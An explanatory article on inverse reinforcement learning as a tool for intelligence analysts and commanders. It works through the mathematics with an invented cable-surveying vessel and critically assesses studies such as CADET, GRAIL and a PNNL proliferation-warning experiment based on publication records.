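# Inverse reinforcement learning in intelligence analysis and tactical decision support

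## What would a program that infers goals do for an analyst or a commander?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what an agent (a person, an organisation or a machine) wants from how it behaves. IRL takes a record of behaviour, such as the routes a driver took or the steps an intruder made through a computer network, and produces a reward function, which is a rule that scores each situation or action by how much the agent wants it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the method in 2000. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a programmer supplies the reward and a program learns by trial and error how to collect as much of it as possible.

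For some tasks, the reward is easy to write down. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Rawat and Rust (2026), gives the example of chess, where a win scores one point, a loss minus one and a draw zero. It is much less clear how to score a robot for cleaning a table, and IRL tries to recover that score from people who already do the job well. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, which is civilian, a team working with Google Maps inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips. Recommendations based on those preferences improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

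Defence researchers would like to do the same with people who have not agreed to share their data. They have proposed using IRL to warn of weapons programmes, profile hackers and anticipate enemy movements, among other things. In most of these proposals, the program would be part of a decision-support system, which is software that gives analyses, predictions or recommendations to the person making a decision. That person is usually an intelligence analyst or a military commander, and the two jobs are rather different.

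### What analysts and commanders decide

Analysts answer their customers' questions, give warnings and monitor events, according to the National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011), a review of how US intelligence agencies could use behavioural and social science. Many spend years or decades on a single region, weapons system or terrorist organisation. They usually deliver a judgement, often qualified by a word like "likely", rather than a decision about what to do.

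Closer to the battlefield, analysts follow a set procedure that the US military calls intelligence preparation of the battlespace. They define the area that matters, describe how terrain, weather and population will affect operations there, evaluate the adversary's forces, and then work out the adversary's possible courses of action. A course of action is a candidate plan that staff put before a commander, such as an attack along one road with a feint on another. Brown, Santos and Bell note in *Knowledge Acquisition for Adversary Course of Action Prediction Models*, a 2002 paper for the US Air Force, that intelligence analysts typically develop the enemy's courses of action while operational planners develop their own side's. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine publication *Joint Intelligence Preparation of the Operational Environment* (2014) presents the whole process as a way to identify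 possible courses of action and support planning.

A lot of evidence comes from intelligence databases, sensors, the news and reports from units in the field. A Canadian defence research report, *Self-improving inference system to support the intelligence preparation of the battlefield* (Bergeron Guyard, 2014), describes analysts who have too much to keep track of, too many problems to solve and too little time.

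After the commander chooses, staff turn the choice into a workable plan. *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning* (Kott and Ownby, 2015) puts this work at about 16 person-hours by hand for a brigade. That is slow once fighting starts. Brown and colleagues concede that the four-step procedure is less useful during an operation than before it, because it takes so much time and information.

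An analyst and a commander need different things from a program that infers an enemy's goals. An analyst could use a ranked list of possible aims, with probabilities and reasons, weeks or months before anything happens. A commander in contact with the enemy needs an estimate that changes as reports arrive, because a correct answer may be useless if it comes an hour late.

### Capability and intention

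Intelligence officers have long separated what an opponent can do from what it will do. Abbot Smith's *Notes on 'Capabilities' in National Intelligence*, an early Cold War essay that the CIA released in 1994, defines a capability as a course of action within a party's power. For example, the Chinese Communists could commit and support about 150,000 troops in Indochina. An analyst can largely work this out from troops, transport and supplies. Smith thought that predicting whether they would send the troops depended on "knowledge, judgment, experience, divination, and luck".

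The stricter military teaching of Smith's day therefore required the intelligence officer to list every enemy capability of any consequence, even those the enemy was unlikely to use. Some held that the commander must prepare for all of them as if their use were certain. Smith doubted that any competent commander had ever worked that way. The method was unworkable for national estimates anyway, because a large country can do far too many things to list.

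Smith therefore gave three grounds for disregarding a capability. Using it might serve none of the country's objectives, go against political, moral or psychological compulsions on its rulers, or require too great a sacrifice. Britain could have conquered Iceland, for example, but Smith saw no need to consider it. Each ground involves a judgement about what the other side wants or fears. An analyst who makes such judgements is using something like an informal reward function, so even an estimate of capabilities depends on a view of intentions. Smith also warned that this view can be unreliable, because objectives change and nations sometimes pursue several conflicting ones at once.

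The same act often fits opposite aims. In the National Research Council's example, a state might recall its diplomats or put its forces on alert because it intends to start a war or because it hopes to prevent one. Evidence helps an analyst distinguish between two aims only to the extent that it is more probable under one than under the other. Suppose, using invented numbers, that nine in ten states planning an attack would recall their diplomats, and eight in ten states trying to deter one would too. An analyst would then learn almost nothing about a state's aim from the recall, however alarming it looked.

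Leaders' statements aren't conclusive evidence of their goals either. A commentary in War on the Rocks, a US magazine on defence and foreign policy, describes the problem as how much weight to give these statements relative to material capabilities, past behaviour and institutional constraints, since leaders have strong incentives to bluff. Commanders face a similar problem on a smaller scale. The US Marine Corps doctrine *Intelligence Theory* treats counts of enemy forces as only a partial guide, and also calls for information on the enemy's methods, training, leadership and morale, which are harder to measure.

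The National Research Council reports that experts beat novices when a task has well-structured cues, but do no better when the cues are ambiguous, as they often are in intelligence work. In the research it cites, foreign-policy specialists predicted political scenarios little better than well-informed lay people. These findings are a decent reason to try something else, but a weaker reason to expect software to succeed, because a program would start from the same ambiguous cues.

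### Aims written in by experts

People tried to automate goal inference before IRL reached the defence literature. In a 2002 design, Brown and colleagues defined intent as the end-state a commander wants, the reason for wanting it, the means of getting there, and the level of commitment. Their program would connect a list of the adversary's goals to two Bayesian networks, in which evidence about one item changes the estimates for the items connected to it. One network covered why the adversary might hold a goal, including its beliefs about itself and US forces. The other covered how it would probably act on that goal. A report that the enemy was moving its Scud missile launchers could raise the probability that it wanted to preserve them, and preserving them might serve a larger political aim.

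People had to supply the goals and connections. Brown and colleagues wanted human experts on the particular adversary to be the most influential source, supplemented by doctrine, historical cases and current political information. They also wanted analysts to be able to inspect and correct the program's reasoning. When they wrote, the project was still in its definition phase, with a prototype due by the end of 2002, so the paper presents a design but no test of whether the program's inferences were good.

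Kott and Ownby called the wider problem adversarial reasoning and set out a research agenda for it. Their paper went online in 2015, but its latest references date from 2007, when Kott was at DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research. The agenda has three themes: recognising the opponent's intent and plans, discovering deception, and forming a strategy that allows for the opponent's countermoves. These themes depend on each other. A program that infers intent from planted evidence will pass its mistake on to whoever is forming the strategy.

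Their main example was CADET, a planning aid for US Army ground operations. An officer entered a rough course of action of perhaps 2 to 20 tasks, and in about 20 seconds the software expanded it into a schedule of up to 500 actions, including enemy reactions and responses to them. The reactions came from rules that experts had written. For example, when one unit was due to pass through another's defensive line, the software looked for enemy artillery within range, assumed it would fire, and planned a counteraction.

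Kott and Ownby had nine officers grade plans for five brigade-sized attacks without telling them whether Army staff or CADET had produced each one. On a ten-point scale, CADET averaged 4.2 and the staff 4.4. That difference could easily be due to chance, but grades this scattered (the standard deviation was about 2) could also hide a modest real difference. Both averages fell below 5, even though that grade was supposed to represent typical Army work. CADET more clearly saved time, taking about 0.4 person-hours per plan against the staff's 16.

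The judges never felt that CADET's plans took too little account of the enemy, but Kott and Ownby called the software's apparent foresight "largely an illusion". It planned backwards from key events that a human had specified, never looked ahead, and did not model deception or the enemy's beliefs and emotions. This seems like a useful warning for the whole subject, since experienced officers can find a plan shrewd about an opponent even when the software that produced it has no real model of that opponent.

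DARPA's next programme, RAID, started in 2004 and aimed to estimate enemy actions in urban fighting in near real time. Its planners recognised that an enemy's most likely move may differ a lot from its theoretically best one because of culture, doctrine and psychology. Game theory can find the best move, but working out how far a particular enemy departs from it requires evidence about that enemy. Bergeron Guyard's project partly met this need with one prototype that reasoned from rules and a second that compared new situations with stored past cases and used machine learning to improve its answers.

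### What learning the aims would add

IRL promised to infer aims from data instead of having experts write them in. Shinde and Doshi (2025), in *Modeling Behavioral Preferences of Cyber Adversaries Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that earlier programs for recognising a hacker's intent assumed it was one of a set of candidates the defender already knew. Their method uses the logs of an attacked computer to estimate how much the attacker cares about goals such as causing damage, staying in the system and erasing evidence.

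This approach still needs experts to choose what an attacker might care about. Shinde and Doshi chose six features, and the data determined only the weight on each. The program cannot represent a preference about anything outside those six. Still, choosing features assumes much less than specifying what a particular enemy wants, and the same six features can describe two attackers with quite different preferences.

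People often confuse two simpler tools with IRL. The first is anomaly detection, which flags behaviour that departs from the usual pattern. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States (PNNL, 2022) describes one such project, in which researchers built a virtual copy of a nuclear reprocessing plant and trained a model to spot patterns in the process data that would indicate someone diverting material. An inspector can learn from an alarm where to look, but not what the diverter wants the material for. For many purposes, the inspector doesn't need to know that.

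Imitation copies actions without inferring their purpose. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) illustrates the difference with a robot that has to cross a city quickly and has some example routes from an expert. An imitator learns to turn right at a certain intersection, but doesn't know what to do at intersections the expert never visited. An IRL program would try to learn that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, which it can apply anywhere on the map. Rawat and Rust point out an advantage of imitation, which is that it works whether or not the person being copied chooses well. IRL has to assume that the person is pursuing some goal at least roughly rationally.

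That assumption makes it possible to predict behaviour in situations without a precedent. Rawat and Rust's example comes from economics, where researchers had independently developed closely related methods. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, with too little variation over the years to show what a lower tax would do. Economists used Danish car buyers' behaviour under the high tax to estimate what they wanted, and then calculated how the same buyers would respond to lower taxes. A good estimate of the enemy's aims might likewise let a commander predict what the enemy will do if a bridge closes for the first time, which a record of past actions won't show.

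*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel, cautions that a learned reward carries over to new conditions only if it captures a stable preference rather than local opportunities, congestion or quirks of the sensors. A convoy that always takes the coast road may prefer it, or the inland bridge may have been down all month. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) adds that in a contest each side's behaviour also depends on what the others are doing, so an opponent's record partly reflects one's own past moves. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ghanem, Howell and colleagues, 2025) says that the usual deep-learning versions of IRL run offline on large batches of data, which limits their use in real time.

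### Whose aims?

The defence proposals apply IRL to three quite different people, and it matters a great deal which one a given result is about.

The most obvious use is to infer an opponent's goals, as with Shinde and Doshi's hackers. Another example is early warning of weapons programmes, which *Inverse Reinforcement Learning based Bayesian Goal Inference Method* (Thomas, Weems and colleagues, 2023) compares to guessing a driver's destination from the first part of the trip. Opponents don't volunteer demonstrations. The observer sees only part of what they do, some of which may be for show, and can rarely find out afterwards what they really wanted.

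A program can also learn from an expert on one's own side, such as a skilled commander or a veteran analyst, so that it might reproduce that person's judgement when they are busy or retired. Such an expert is willing to help and can, given time, provide many demonstrations. They can also review the program's choices and point out mistakes. The main danger is choosing the wrong expert, since *Principles of Robot Autonomy* warns that learning from demonstrations may give disappointing results when the expert is inconsistent or not very good.

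Finally, a program can model the person it advises. The Google Maps work inferred travellers' preferences to recommend better routes. A military version might learn which risks a commander accepts and rank courses of action to match. This could save the commander from reading plans they would never approve, but it could also keep showing them the kind of plan they already like, even when they most need to see an unwelcome option.

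Before turning to adversaries, Brown and colleagues had built programs that used keystrokes, mouse movements and window events to infer what computer users were trying to do. They regarded those models as proven in cooperative settings, where they could assume that every relevant observation was available and precise. They acknowledged that observations of an adversary may be missing or unreliable, and that some may be deliberately deceptive.

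## How does a program work out a goal from behaviour?

Almost every version of IRL begins with a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of choice over time. It consists of the states an agent can be in, the actions it can take, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and a reward function. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A discount factor between 0 and 1 makes rewards count for less the later they arrive.

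A policy gives the probability that the agent takes each available action in each state. An IRL program infers the reward from one or more trajectories, which are recorded sequences of states and actions.

In an invented example, a vessel is crossing a long stretch of sea above a communications cable, and every hour it either loiters or sails on. From past traffic, an analyst estimates a 0.9 probability that it is a fishing boat heading for better grounds and a 0.1 probability that it is surveying the cable. The analyst can see the vessel's track but not the crew's orders.

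### From a goal to a score for each action

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treated the reward as a weighted sum of known features and left the program to deal with the weights. For driving, the features might include collisions and keeping to the middle lane:

R(s, a) = w₁ × f₁(s, a) + w₂ × f₂(s, a) + …

Here s is the state, a is the action, each f is a feature and each w is its weight. Two features are enough for the vessel. "Progress" is 1 for an hour of sailing on and 0 for an hour of loitering, while "time over the cable" is the reverse. A fishing crew might put a weight of 0.2 on progress and −0.8 on time over the cable, where it burns fuel and catches nothing. A survey crew might put −0.8 on progress and 0.2 on time over the cable.

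The reward for a single hour isn't enough to predict what a crew will do, because some actions pay off only later. IRL methods therefore use a quantity called Q. Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s now and acts optimally from then on:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + discount × (expected value of the best Q in the next state)

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and every hour above the cable is much like the last. A fishing boat that keeps sailing collects 0.2 + 0.18 + 0.162 and so on, which adds up to 2. If it loiters for one hour and then sails on, it gets −0.8 + 0.9 × 2 = 1. Sailing on therefore has a Q of 2 and loitering has a Q of 1. For a survey ship, the two values are swapped.

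### Rewards that would make the behaviour optimal

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out which reward functions would make an observed policy optimal. A policy is optimal if the agent could never gain by taking a different action for one step and then returning to the policy. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, Krishnamurthy (2025) writes these conditions as a finite set of linear inequalities in the unknown rewards. To write them down, the observer needs to know the agent's policy and the transition probabilities.

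If the vessel loiters every hour, the inequalities require only that an hour of loitering be worth at least as much as an hour of sailing. (Ng and Russell attached rewards to states rather than actions, but the reasoning is the same.) The survey crew's rewards of 0.2 for loitering and −0.8 for sailing satisfy this condition, as do rewards of 500 and 0. Rewards of 0 and 0 also satisfy it, because a crew that gains nothing from either action can't do better than loiter. Later proofs established that more data doesn't necessarily remove this ambiguity.

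To choose among all these answers, Ng and Russell added two preferences, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes. The first is for rewards that make the observed action beat the next best by as much as possible, within a limit on the size of the rewards. The second is for small rewards, with zeros in most states. A standard technique called linear programming then efficiently finds the best compromise between the two.

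If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the gap is widest when loitering is worth 1 and sailing on is worth −1. Those values describe a crew as keen on the cable as the scale allows. But the track only showed that loitering was no worse than sailing on, and any stronger preference came from the rule for choosing rewards.

Assuming strict optimality also works badly for mixed behaviour. Suppose the vessel loiters for three hours in every four and sails on in the fourth, while its state in the model stays the same. This is optimal only under rewards that make the two actions exactly equal in value, which is a strange conclusion when the vessel loiters most of the time.

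### Matching what the agent accumulates

Abbeel and Ng found a way to copy an expert's performance without identifying the true reward. They add up each feature of the expert's behaviour over time, discounting later amounts, and call the average totals the feature expectations. A vessel that always loiters has totals of 0 for progress and 10 for time over the cable (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on). Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, any two policies with the same totals earn the same reward, whatever the weights.

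The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy and computes its totals. It then finds the weights under which the expert outperforms every policy found so far by the largest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds it to the collection. It repeats this until the largest margin is close to zero. At that point, some policy in the collection does nearly as well as the expert under the true reward, even though that reward is still unknown.

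This is enough for the designer of a robot that has to drive like a person. It is much less useful to an intelligence analyst, who doesn't want to operate the vessel and cares mainly about the weights. Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm does not necessarily recover the underlying reward.

They also proved how many recorded trajectories are enough. For the vessel, with its two features and discount factor of 0.9, their formula gives about 1,750 recorded voyages. That is enough for the learned policy to score within 1 point of the expert with 95% confidence, on a scale where no policy can earn more than 10. This is a worst-case guarantee, and far fewer voyages may be enough in practice, but few analysts have anything like 1,750 by the same adversary.

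### Maximum entropy

Many different patterns of behaviour can produce the same feature totals. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, chose among them with a principle from statistics, which is to pick the probability distribution that matches the observed totals and otherwise commits to as little as possible. When actions have predictable results, the principle leads to a simple formula for the probability of a whole path:

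P(path) is proportional to exp(total reward along the path)

A path's probability rises exponentially with its reward, so paths with equal rewards are equally likely. An agent can occasionally take a poor path without contradicting the model. To learn the weights, the program compares the feature totals in the data with the totals its current weights predict. If the real vessel spends more time over the cable than predicted, the program raises the weight on that feature. It keeps adjusting the weights until the totals match.

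The vessel loiters three hours in four, so the odds of loitering are three to one. Under the exponential rule, this means an hour of loitering is worth about 1.1 more than an hour of sailing, because exp(1.1) is about 3. The data determine only this difference, so rewards of 1.1 for loitering and 0 for sailing fit exactly as well as 0.1 and −1.

Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, whose satellite-navigation records covered more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. The road network had over 300,000 segments, and 22 features described properties such as road type, speed and turns. For trips the program hadn't seen, the route it calculated as most likely between the given start and end points shared an average of 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72.4% for the fastest route. The improvement was modest, and the program had the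 advantage of knowing the destination, which is often what an intelligence analyst wants to find out.

The exact version of the method requires each action to have one certain result. For actions with random results, Ziebart and colleagues used an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on behaviour. That assumption is nearly true for a road network, but probably not for an attacker whose break-in attempts often fail.

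### Bayesian inference and the vessel

In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir argued that a typical IRL problem contains too little information to justify a single answer. They proposed giving every possible reward function a probability. The observer first judges how plausible each reward function is before seeing any behaviour (the prior), then updates these probabilities with each action the agent takes.

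To do this, the program needs to know how likely each action would be under each reward function. Ramachandran and Amir assumed that actions with a higher Q are exponentially more likely:

P(a | s) = exp(beta × Q(s, a)) ÷ (the sum of exp(beta × Q) over all available actions)

Beta, the rationality parameter, is how strongly the agent is assumed to favour better actions over worse ones. (Ramachandran and Amir call it alpha.) According to *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agent acts completely at random when beta is 0 and always takes the best action as beta approaches infinity.

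With beta set to 1, the probabilities that the vessel loiters in a given hour are:

- if it is surveying, e² ÷ (e¹ + e²) = 7.39 ÷ 10.11 = 0.73
- if it is fishing, e¹ ÷ (e¹ + e²) = 2.72 ÷ 10.11 = 0.27

The analyst sees it loiter once. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the matching probability and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

P(surveying) = (0.1 × 0.73) ÷ (0.1 × 0.73 + 0.9 × 0.27) = 0.23

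One loiter has more than doubled the probability of surveying, but fishing remains much more likely because fishing boats are so much more common. After three independent loiters, each 0.73 and 0.27 enters the formula three times:

P(surveying) = (0.1 × 0.73³) ÷ (0.1 × 0.73³ + 0.9 × 0.27³) = 0.69

Now suppose the analyst had set beta to 0.3, thinking that crews are rather haphazard. A survey ship would then loiter with probability 0.57 and a fishing boat with probability 0.43. The same three loiters give:

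P(surveying) = (0.1 × 0.57³) ÷ (0.1 × 0.57³ + 0.9 × 0.43³) = 0.21

Both calculations use the same vessel, track and prior, but with a beta of 1 the analyst would report that the vessel is probably surveying the cable, and with a beta of 0.3 that it is probably fishing. The table shows a wider range of settings.

| Beta | Chance of loitering if fishing | Chance of loitering if surveying | P(surveying) after one loiter | P(surveying) after three |
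|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.98 |

The assumed value of beta can therefore determine the conclusion. More evidence would eventually help. The probability that the goal is surveying passes one half after three loiters if beta is 1 and after eight if beta is 0.3, but a commander may have to act before seeing eight.

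The maximum entropy formula gives the same answers here as the Bayesian one with a beta of 1, because loitering now doesn't change the vessel's later options. The two can disagree when an action does change later options. Ziebart and colleagues describe three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first stretch. Their maximum entropy formula gives each route a probability of one third. The Bayesian formula works action by action and divides the probability at every fork, so it gives half to the separate route and a quarter to each of the others. An analyst using it could mistake the effect of the road layout for a preference.

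Priors can express more than a choice between two goals. Ramachandran and Amir suggest one for problems where most states probably carry almost no reward, and another for planning problems in which a few states are goals and the rest are worth little. They also proved that Ng and Russell's method is a special case of their own, which returns the single most probable reward function given a prior of the first kind and a fully known, optimal policy. A single reward function can be a poor summary when several quite different ones are plausible.

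The drawback of Ramachandran and Amir's approach is computing time. It examines a great many candidate reward functions, and the program has to solve the whole MDP to find Q for each one. The number of states also grows quickly. Dividing a ship's latitude, longitude, heading and speed into 100 steps each produces 100 million states.

In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) avoid most of this work by estimating Q first, then calculating the reward from it with one subtraction. For a fishing boat sailing on, the reward is 2 − 0.9 × 2 = 0.2, the figure the example began with. Their method is the first Bayesian IRL method shown to learn from raw pixels, and they tested it on tasks that included two Atari games. It still uses the same exponential formula with the same beta, so its greater efficiency doesn't settle what beta should be.

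### Where does beta come from?

Researchers either fix beta in advance or estimate it along with the reward weights, according to *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026). The problem with estimating it is that the formula contains only the product of beta and Q, so doubling every reward and halving beta leaves that product unchanged. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) explains that an observer therefore can't tell a careful agent with little to gain from a careless agent with a lot to gain.

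*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that if the observer assumes the wrong level of randomness, the result amounts to the right reward multiplied by a constant. The order of the agent's preferences and its best policy stay the same, so an analyst who only wants to know whether an attacker cares more about stealth than damage may not need an accurate beta.

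The vessel case is different because the analyst has already fixed the Q values for both goals, so a wrong beta directly distorts the probabilities. But fixed Q values also let the analyst check beta. If beta is 1, boats known to be fishing should loiter above the cable in about 27 hours out of 100. If it is 0.3, they should do so in about 43. A month of ordinary traffic records might be enough to determine beta for fishing boats, but survey crews may be more or less disciplined than fishing crews, and there will be far fewer confirmed cases to check.

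A single rationality parameter may also be too crude, because people attend to some things and neglect others. *Robots That Know What to Ask* therefore gives each feature its own parameter. A crew might be very careful about fuel but pay no attention to what lies on the seabed.

Economists who use nearly the same formula usually explain the apparent randomness differently, as Rawat and Rust describe. In these economists' models, the agent chooses optimally but uses information the observer doesn't have, so its choices only look random from outside. For example, a captain might loiter because of an engine fault or a radio message.

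The arithmetic treated the three loiters as independent. If one broken engine caused all three, the analyst has seen one event recorded three times, and the probability of surveying should be nearer 0.23 than 0.69. Ramachandran and Amir can multiply the probabilities because they assume that the agent follows an unchanging policy. They also assume that the agent isn't trying things out to see what happens.

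### What the analyst supplies first

Before the program sees any behaviour, the analyst or a modeller working with them must provide everything in this table. These inputs determine much of the answer.

| Input | In the vessel example | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| States | Above the cable, with every hour alike | Weather or nearby ships change what the crew does |
| Actions | Loiter or sail on | The vessel lowers equipment while moving slowly |
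| Features | Progress and time over the cable | The crew is avoiding a patrol boat |
| Transition model | The vessel does what the crew intends | It is drifting with a dead engine |
| Candidate goals and priors | Fishing 0.9, surveying 0.1 | It is waiting for a berth in port |
| Beta | 1 | Real crews are closer to 0.3 |

The discount factor is another input, and a crew with a deadline may discount the future more steeply than one without.

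A program that learns the weights from data doesn't need a list of candidate goals, and some programs learn the transition model too. But real applications can also need a way to recognise actions in raw data. Shinde and Doshi described a hacked computer with four state variables, such as whether the intruder had gained administrator privileges, and eight possible actions, such as downloading a tool or deleting evidence. Computer logs don't record these actions directly, so Shinde and Doshi had to write templates that recognise each one in a tangle of processes and files. If a template misses an action, that action is missing from the trajectory given to IRL.

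### Choosing a goal from a list

The vessel calculation started with two complete reward functions, one for each goal, and estimated which better explained an unfinished track. This is goal inference, which many computer scientists call goal recognition. The calculation did not recover a reward function, which would have meant estimating the weights themselves, usually from many complete trajectories. Goal inference can give an answer after a single action, but it can only choose among the goals it was given.

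Learning people's preferences and inferring their goals work well together. Ziebart and colleagues learned taxi drivers' road preferences from trips with known destinations, assuming that these preferences are the same wherever the driver is going. They then used the learned preferences to predict a driver's destination from the first part of a trip, with five candidate destinations. A driver who goes west is taking a very inefficient route to anywhere in the east, so the eastern destinations become less likely. The prior probability of each destination came from past trips.

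A more recent method, GRAIL, learns separately for each goal. In *GRAIL*, Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2026) object that goal-recognition programs usually assume people take the best route. Their example is a man who has two equally quick ways to the grocery shop and always takes the one through the park. If he leaves home walking east, away from the park, he is probably going to work. A program that uses only distances can't infer this, because both routes to the shop are equally quick.

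GRAIL collects demonstrations of the agent pursuing each candidate goal and trains one policy per goal. Given a new partial trajectory, it measures how far each policy's predicted actions are from the observed ones and picks the goal whose policy matches best. Elhadad and colleagues trained the policies in three ways. The first copies the demonstrated actions directly, the second trains a policy until a separate program can't distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrations, and the third uses a form of IRL that also learns a reward.

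Tests of GRAIL used a simulated robot arm and a small grid where an agent moves towards one of up to six goals. When the agent had a habitual route, as in the park example, all three versions of GRAIL identified the goal perfectly from the first 20 to 40% of the path. An earlier program that assumes optimal behaviour scored about the same as chance, between 0.3 and 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect. When there were six goals, the agent made pointless turns and only 10% of the path was visible, GRAIL's versions scored 0.42 to 0.47 and the earlier program scored 0.31. When there were only two goals and the agent behaved optimally, the earlier program did slightly better than GRAIL from the same 10% of the path.

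IRL contributed little to these results. On the grid, the IRL version scored below the version with the second program in every test with optimal or wasteful paths. It also took about 240 seconds to train per goal, compared with 5 seconds for direct copying. GRAIL doesn't use the learned reward when it recognises goals, only the policy learned with it. An analyst may not need IRL to pick a goal from a short list if there are demonstrations of every goal on it.

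Those demonstrations are hard to get for an adversary. The grid experiments used only seven training examples per goal, but even seven confirmed tracks of the same navy surveying cables would be difficult to collect. GRAIL also assumes that the true goal is on its list. If the list contained only "fishing" and "surveying", it would assign one of those goals to a vessel that was waiting for a berth.

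Elhadad and colleagues note that calibrated probabilities could estimate uncertainty better than GRAIL's current scores. The scores also don't account for a prior. After a single loiter, the vessel's behaviour would match the surveying policy better than the fishing policy, so GRAIL would output surveying. The Bayesian calculation with a beta of 1, however, still makes fishing more than three times as likely as surveying.

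## Can it warn analysts what someone is working towards?

Most methods for detecting nuclear proliferation work only after a country or group has acquired the material or technology it wanted. In 2023, Thomas and colleagues at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) tried to get an earlier warning by applying goal inference to scientific publications. A scientist's papers form a path through research topics, as a driver's positions form a path across a map. If scientists who end up working on a certain subject tend to take similar paths to it, a program might recognise that another scientist is heading towards that subject before they reach it.

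The test case was a civil project, Australia's OPAL reactor. This 20-megawatt research reactor produces neutron beams for studying materials and radioisotopes for detecting and treating cancer. Thomas and colleagues searched Scopus, a database of academic literature, for papers from 2004 to 2008 that mentioned both "Opal" and "reactor". They chose a 2008 paper about the reactor's cryogenic engineering. Five of its nine authors had earlier publications in the database. The program had to infer from those publications that each of the five was working towards the subject of the OPAL paper.

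### From papers to a map

By the end of 2008 the five authors had written 278 papers and their co-authors had written another 28,918, for a total of 29,196. Thomas and colleagues used a statistical technique that groups words occurring together to find ten topics in the titles and abstracts. They gave every paper a weight for each topic and divided the range of each topic's weights into five bands. A paper's ten bands placed it in one cell of a ten-dimensional grid, and each occupied cell became a state.

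The grid has nearly 10 million possible cells, but the papers occupied only 603. Each occupied cell held about 48 papers on average, so a cell covers a broad mix of topics rather than a particular project. An author "reached the goal" by publishing any paper in the same cell as the OPAL paper, even if it was unrelated to OPAL.

Each action was the number of years, from 0 to 15, between an author's consecutive papers. An author who published in one cell in 1998 and in another in 2001 took the action "3". Thomas and colleagues estimated the transition probabilities by counting how many authors made each move. They ignored consecutive papers in the same cell, so ten papers in a row on one subject count as a single visit. This produced 403 author trajectories.

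They acknowledge that there are other ways to define states and actions, and this definition of an action is strange. A ship's crew chooses whether to loiter or sail on, and that choice determines where the ship is an hour later. A scientist mainly chooses what to work on, but in this model the only choice is how long to wait, and the next topic follows by chance. A three-year gap might reflect a slow journal or a new baby, so a reward for it is hard to interpret as part of anyone's aim.

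### Learning and scoring the goals

Thomas and colleagues chose four cells as candidate goals. One was the OPAL cell, and they picked the other three arbitrarily, except that all four had to have different main topics. They collected the trajectories of other authors who had ended up in each one (16 for the OPAL cell, and 14, 18 and 15 for the others). They then fitted a separate set of rewards to each group with maximum entropy IRL, which adjusts the rewards until the predicted behaviour matches the observed behaviour.

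After 3,000 rounds of adjustment, the correlation between predicted and observed visits was close to 1. However, the model had no features like "progress" or "time over the cable", so it needed a separate reward for every state and every combination of state and action, which could mean up to 9,648 adjustable numbers. The 16 OPAL trajectories contain only 224 moves. A model with that many adjustable numbers can match its training data this closely without learning anything that applies to a new author.

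The program then scored each test author's moves as follows:

1. For each goal, it compared the probability of reaching that goal from the author's new cell with the probability of reaching it from the old one. A move that doubled the probability was evidence for the goal.
2. It combined this with a prior, based on how earlier authors had travelled from the old cell to that goal, to get a posterior probability for the single move.
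3. It added up the posteriors for all the author's moves so far.
4. It divided each goal's total by the sum for all four goals, and named the goal with the largest share.

The program correctly identified the OPAL cell as the destination for three of the five authors after two moves and for four after eleven. For the first three, the OPAL cell took the lead after the first or second move, at least 11 moves before they arrived. The fourth seemed to be heading for cell 582 for the first eight moves. The OPAL cell was level with a third candidate at moves nine and ten, and led from move eleven. The fifth also seemed to be heading for cell 582 almost to the end. At move 13 of 14 the OPAL cell was ahead by 0.0008, which Thomas and colleagues sensibly treat as a tie.

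### How much five authors can show

Getting three out of five right after two moves (60%) is better than the 25% expected from guessing at random among four goals, but random guessing would do at least that well about one time in ten. Three successes in five are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Four out of five is harder to attribute to luck, since random guessing would do that well less than 2% of the time, but it came only three moves from the end. These calculations also treat the five authors as independent, though they wrote a paper together and may well have written earlier ones together too.

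A more basic problem is that all five authors in the test reached the OPAL cell, so a program that always answered "OPAL" would have scored five out of five. To rule this out, Thomas and colleagues would have needed to include authors who went elsewhere. They had some candidates, since at least 335 of their 403 trajectories were not used to fit the rewards or in the test. Without such a test, the program's false alarm rate is unknown.

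The study also relied on hindsight that an analyst wouldn't have. Thomas and colleagues started from a known outcome and worked backwards to the people involved. They derived the ten topics from 270 of the test authors' papers, leaving out eight from 2008 to reduce overlap with the OPAL paper. The other papers on the grid came from the same authors' collaborators. The map therefore suited these five people unusually well. An analyst looking for an unknown programme wouldn't know whose papers to build the map from.

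Thomas and colleagues also used the known outcome to decide where to start watching. The five authors had each made between 14 and 78 moves before reaching the OPAL cell, and the study kept only each author's last 14. For the author with 78 moves, a correct answer "after two moves" therefore came after 66. Someone following a live publication record cannot tell when the last 14 moves have begun.

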